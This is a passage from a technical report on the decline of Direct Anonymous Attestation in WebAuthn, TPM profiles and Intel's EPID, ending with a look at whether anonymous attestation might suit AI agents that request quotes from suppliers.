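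On 28 April 2020, *Remove ECDAA?* (de Water, 2020) reported finding no support for ECDAA in the source code of Chromium or Firefox, or among the certified devices listed in FIDO's metadata service. De Water asked whthe WebAuthn standard should drop ECDAA, as it had recently dropped other features that nobody had implemented. On 27 May, the contributor =JeffH merged *Remove mentions of ECDAA* (=JeffH, 2020), the change that removed it.

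FIDO nevertheless published its ECDAA specification as a proposed standard two years later, in May 2022. FIDO described the specification as stable, but the main web standard that might have used ECDAA no longer mentioned it.

### Optional in PC TPMs

The Trusted Computing Group's library specification describes everything a TPM can do, and separate profiles state which of those features each kind of computer needs. According to the change history in the group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025), version 1.05 made the DAA algorithm, its 256-bit curve, and the commit command optional. The entry gives no reason for the change and no date, though the previous version appeared in February 2020.

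All three remain optional in a draft from December 2025. It requires two post-quantum algorithms, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signing, but has no post-quantum replacement for DAA.

### The end of EPID

EPID stayed in use longer than the other versions, but it depended on one company, Intel, to check its SGX quotes. Intel shut down the checking service, including every version of its API, on 2 April 2025. It said that many of the older products that used EPID were past the end of their servicing lives, and that newer ones supported only DCAP.

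Intel then removed EPID from its SGX platform software for Linux and the matching software development kit on 5 March 2026 (Intel, 2026). It also stopped distributing the enclaves that enrolled machines and signed EPID quotes. Owners of old processors can keep the old software, but they have nowhere to send the quotes.

Ordinary DAA would have failed more gradually, because suppliers can go on accepting a closed issuer's credentials until those expire.

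### The IETF draft

The draft by Birkholz and colleagues was the most recent attempt to include DAA in a general attestation standard. They posted its ninth revision on 2 March 2026, and it expired on 3 September while still in the working group's last call. The IETF's page gives no reason. Internet-Drafts expire after about six months unless somebody updates them, so the expiry does not mean that the group rejected it, and the authors could still post a new version. During last call, a draft mostly needs people to read it and say that they want it, and apparently too few did so in time.

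### Five explanations

Nobody seems to have published a study of why DAA failed to spread. The next table separates what the sources establish from what they only suggest.

| Explanation | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Many schemes had errors, and critics told developers to wait | That this put off companies that would otherwise have used DAA |
| Missing issuers | FIDO left the technical details of enrolment to device makers, and its metadata service showed no ECDAA devices | That too few companies wanted to run an issuer |
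| Dependence on Intel | Only Intel could check EPID quotes from SGX, and it closed the service | That wariness of this dependence discouraged use earlier |
| Data centres wanted control | DCAP lets them store certificates and check quotes themselves | That they asked for this and did not mind losing anonymity |
| Weak demand from verifiers | The two main open-source browsers had no ECDAA support, and Perlman knew of no use | That few websites saw any benefit |

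Complexity can be only part of the explanation. EPID was at least as complicated as DAA, and people used it because Intel's software hid the mathematics. The faults in TPM 2.0 cannot explain the early years, because the RSA version of DAA had been available for ten years before TPM 2.0 appeared in 2014. Perlman's message suggests that the RSA version had no significant users either. Complexity probably did more harm later, when it gave WebAuthn developers a reason to postpone something they did not urgently need.

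Missing issuers and weak demand reinforced each other. A company has no reason to run an issuer until websites accept its credentials, and websites have no reason to accept credentials that no device holds, so someone has to bear the cost of starting first. Intel could do this because it made the processors, ran the issuer and checked the attestation quotes, but it could also end the system by itself.

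DAA also protects the device owner's privacy but leaves most of the work to others. The device maker must build and enrol the hardware, and the website must install new verification software, even though it gains nothing directly from being unable to recognise a device. FIDO's shared group keys already gave users some privacy and required only ordinary signatures. Their weakness appears only after somebody extracts a key, so it is easy to put off dealing with it.

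The data-centre explanation is plausible for EPID but explains little about TPMs. A company that checks its own servers wants to know exactly which one is answering, as Fedorkow and colleagues found with routers. In its announcement, Intel mentioned the age of its products but not its customers' wishes, so the connection is an inference. If the inference is right, EPID lost its purpose when SGX moved from personal computers, whose owners might want anonymity, to servers, whose operators mostly did not.

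Weak demand from verifiers seems to be the most important cause, because it explains both the long disuse of the RSA version and the lack of issuers. It is also one of the hardest causes to document, since websites rarely publish their reasons for not adopting a protocol.

### What is different for agents

A confidential virtual machine can avoid the TPM's limitations. If a measured program holds the DAA secret, as in OPERA, it can use the corrected schemes and choose its own bases, so the host never gets an oracle. It can also use a stronger curve. Paragon relays a suggestion to replace FIDO's 256-bit curve with BLS12-381, a newer pairing curve. This change is simple in software but would require new firmware or a new chip in a TPM. However, the secret is then in the virtual machine's memory, where a physical attack on the processor may expose it.

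Speed is no longer a serious obstacle either. Lehmann describes the RSA version as very slow, but OPERA produced a signature in about five milliseconds.

An independent issuer is also easier to set up, because the processor maker does not have to build anything new. The issuer can enrol confidential virtual machines using their ordinary attestation quotes.

Demand for anonymous attestation may also be stronger for AI agents than it was for security keys. A person who registers a security key is usually opening an account, so the website will recognise them anyway. The furniture firm's agent asks for prices before it has any relationship with the supplier, and the supplier wants to know what kind of program is calling. Anonymity could benefit both sides, because some firms might refuse to attest if doing so revealed which enquiries were theirs. This is a prediction, and nobody has yet shown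 that suppliers would pay for such a system.

### What has not changed

The supplier still has simpler alternatives. It can require every agent to log in, which lets it limit enquiries and ban bad customers without checking any hardware. It can also accept results from a checking service, which needs only ordinary signatures. DAA has to offer enough advantages over these to justify the extra work.

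An agent service would also face FIDO's start-up problem. Its issuer and first few suppliers would have to agree on a format, a curve and a set of acceptable hardware without a finished IETF standard. EPID's example suggests they should avoid any design that requires one company to take part in every check.

A firm cannot assume that its computer's TPM supports DAA, because the December 2025 draft makes support optional. The only pairing curve the draft lists is the 256-bit one that FIDO tells developers to avoid. The draft also doesn't require manufacturers to install an endorsement certificate, which an issuer normally needs to enrol a machine remotely. Software can query a TPM for the algorithms, curves and commands it supports, so the firm can find out in a few seconds whether its chip could take part.

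The answer may be different for a virtual TPM in a rented machine. The profile allows TPMs made entirely of software, so a cloud company could add DAA to one without new hardware. But the profile gives the company no reason to do so, and the firm renting the machine would have to ask for it.
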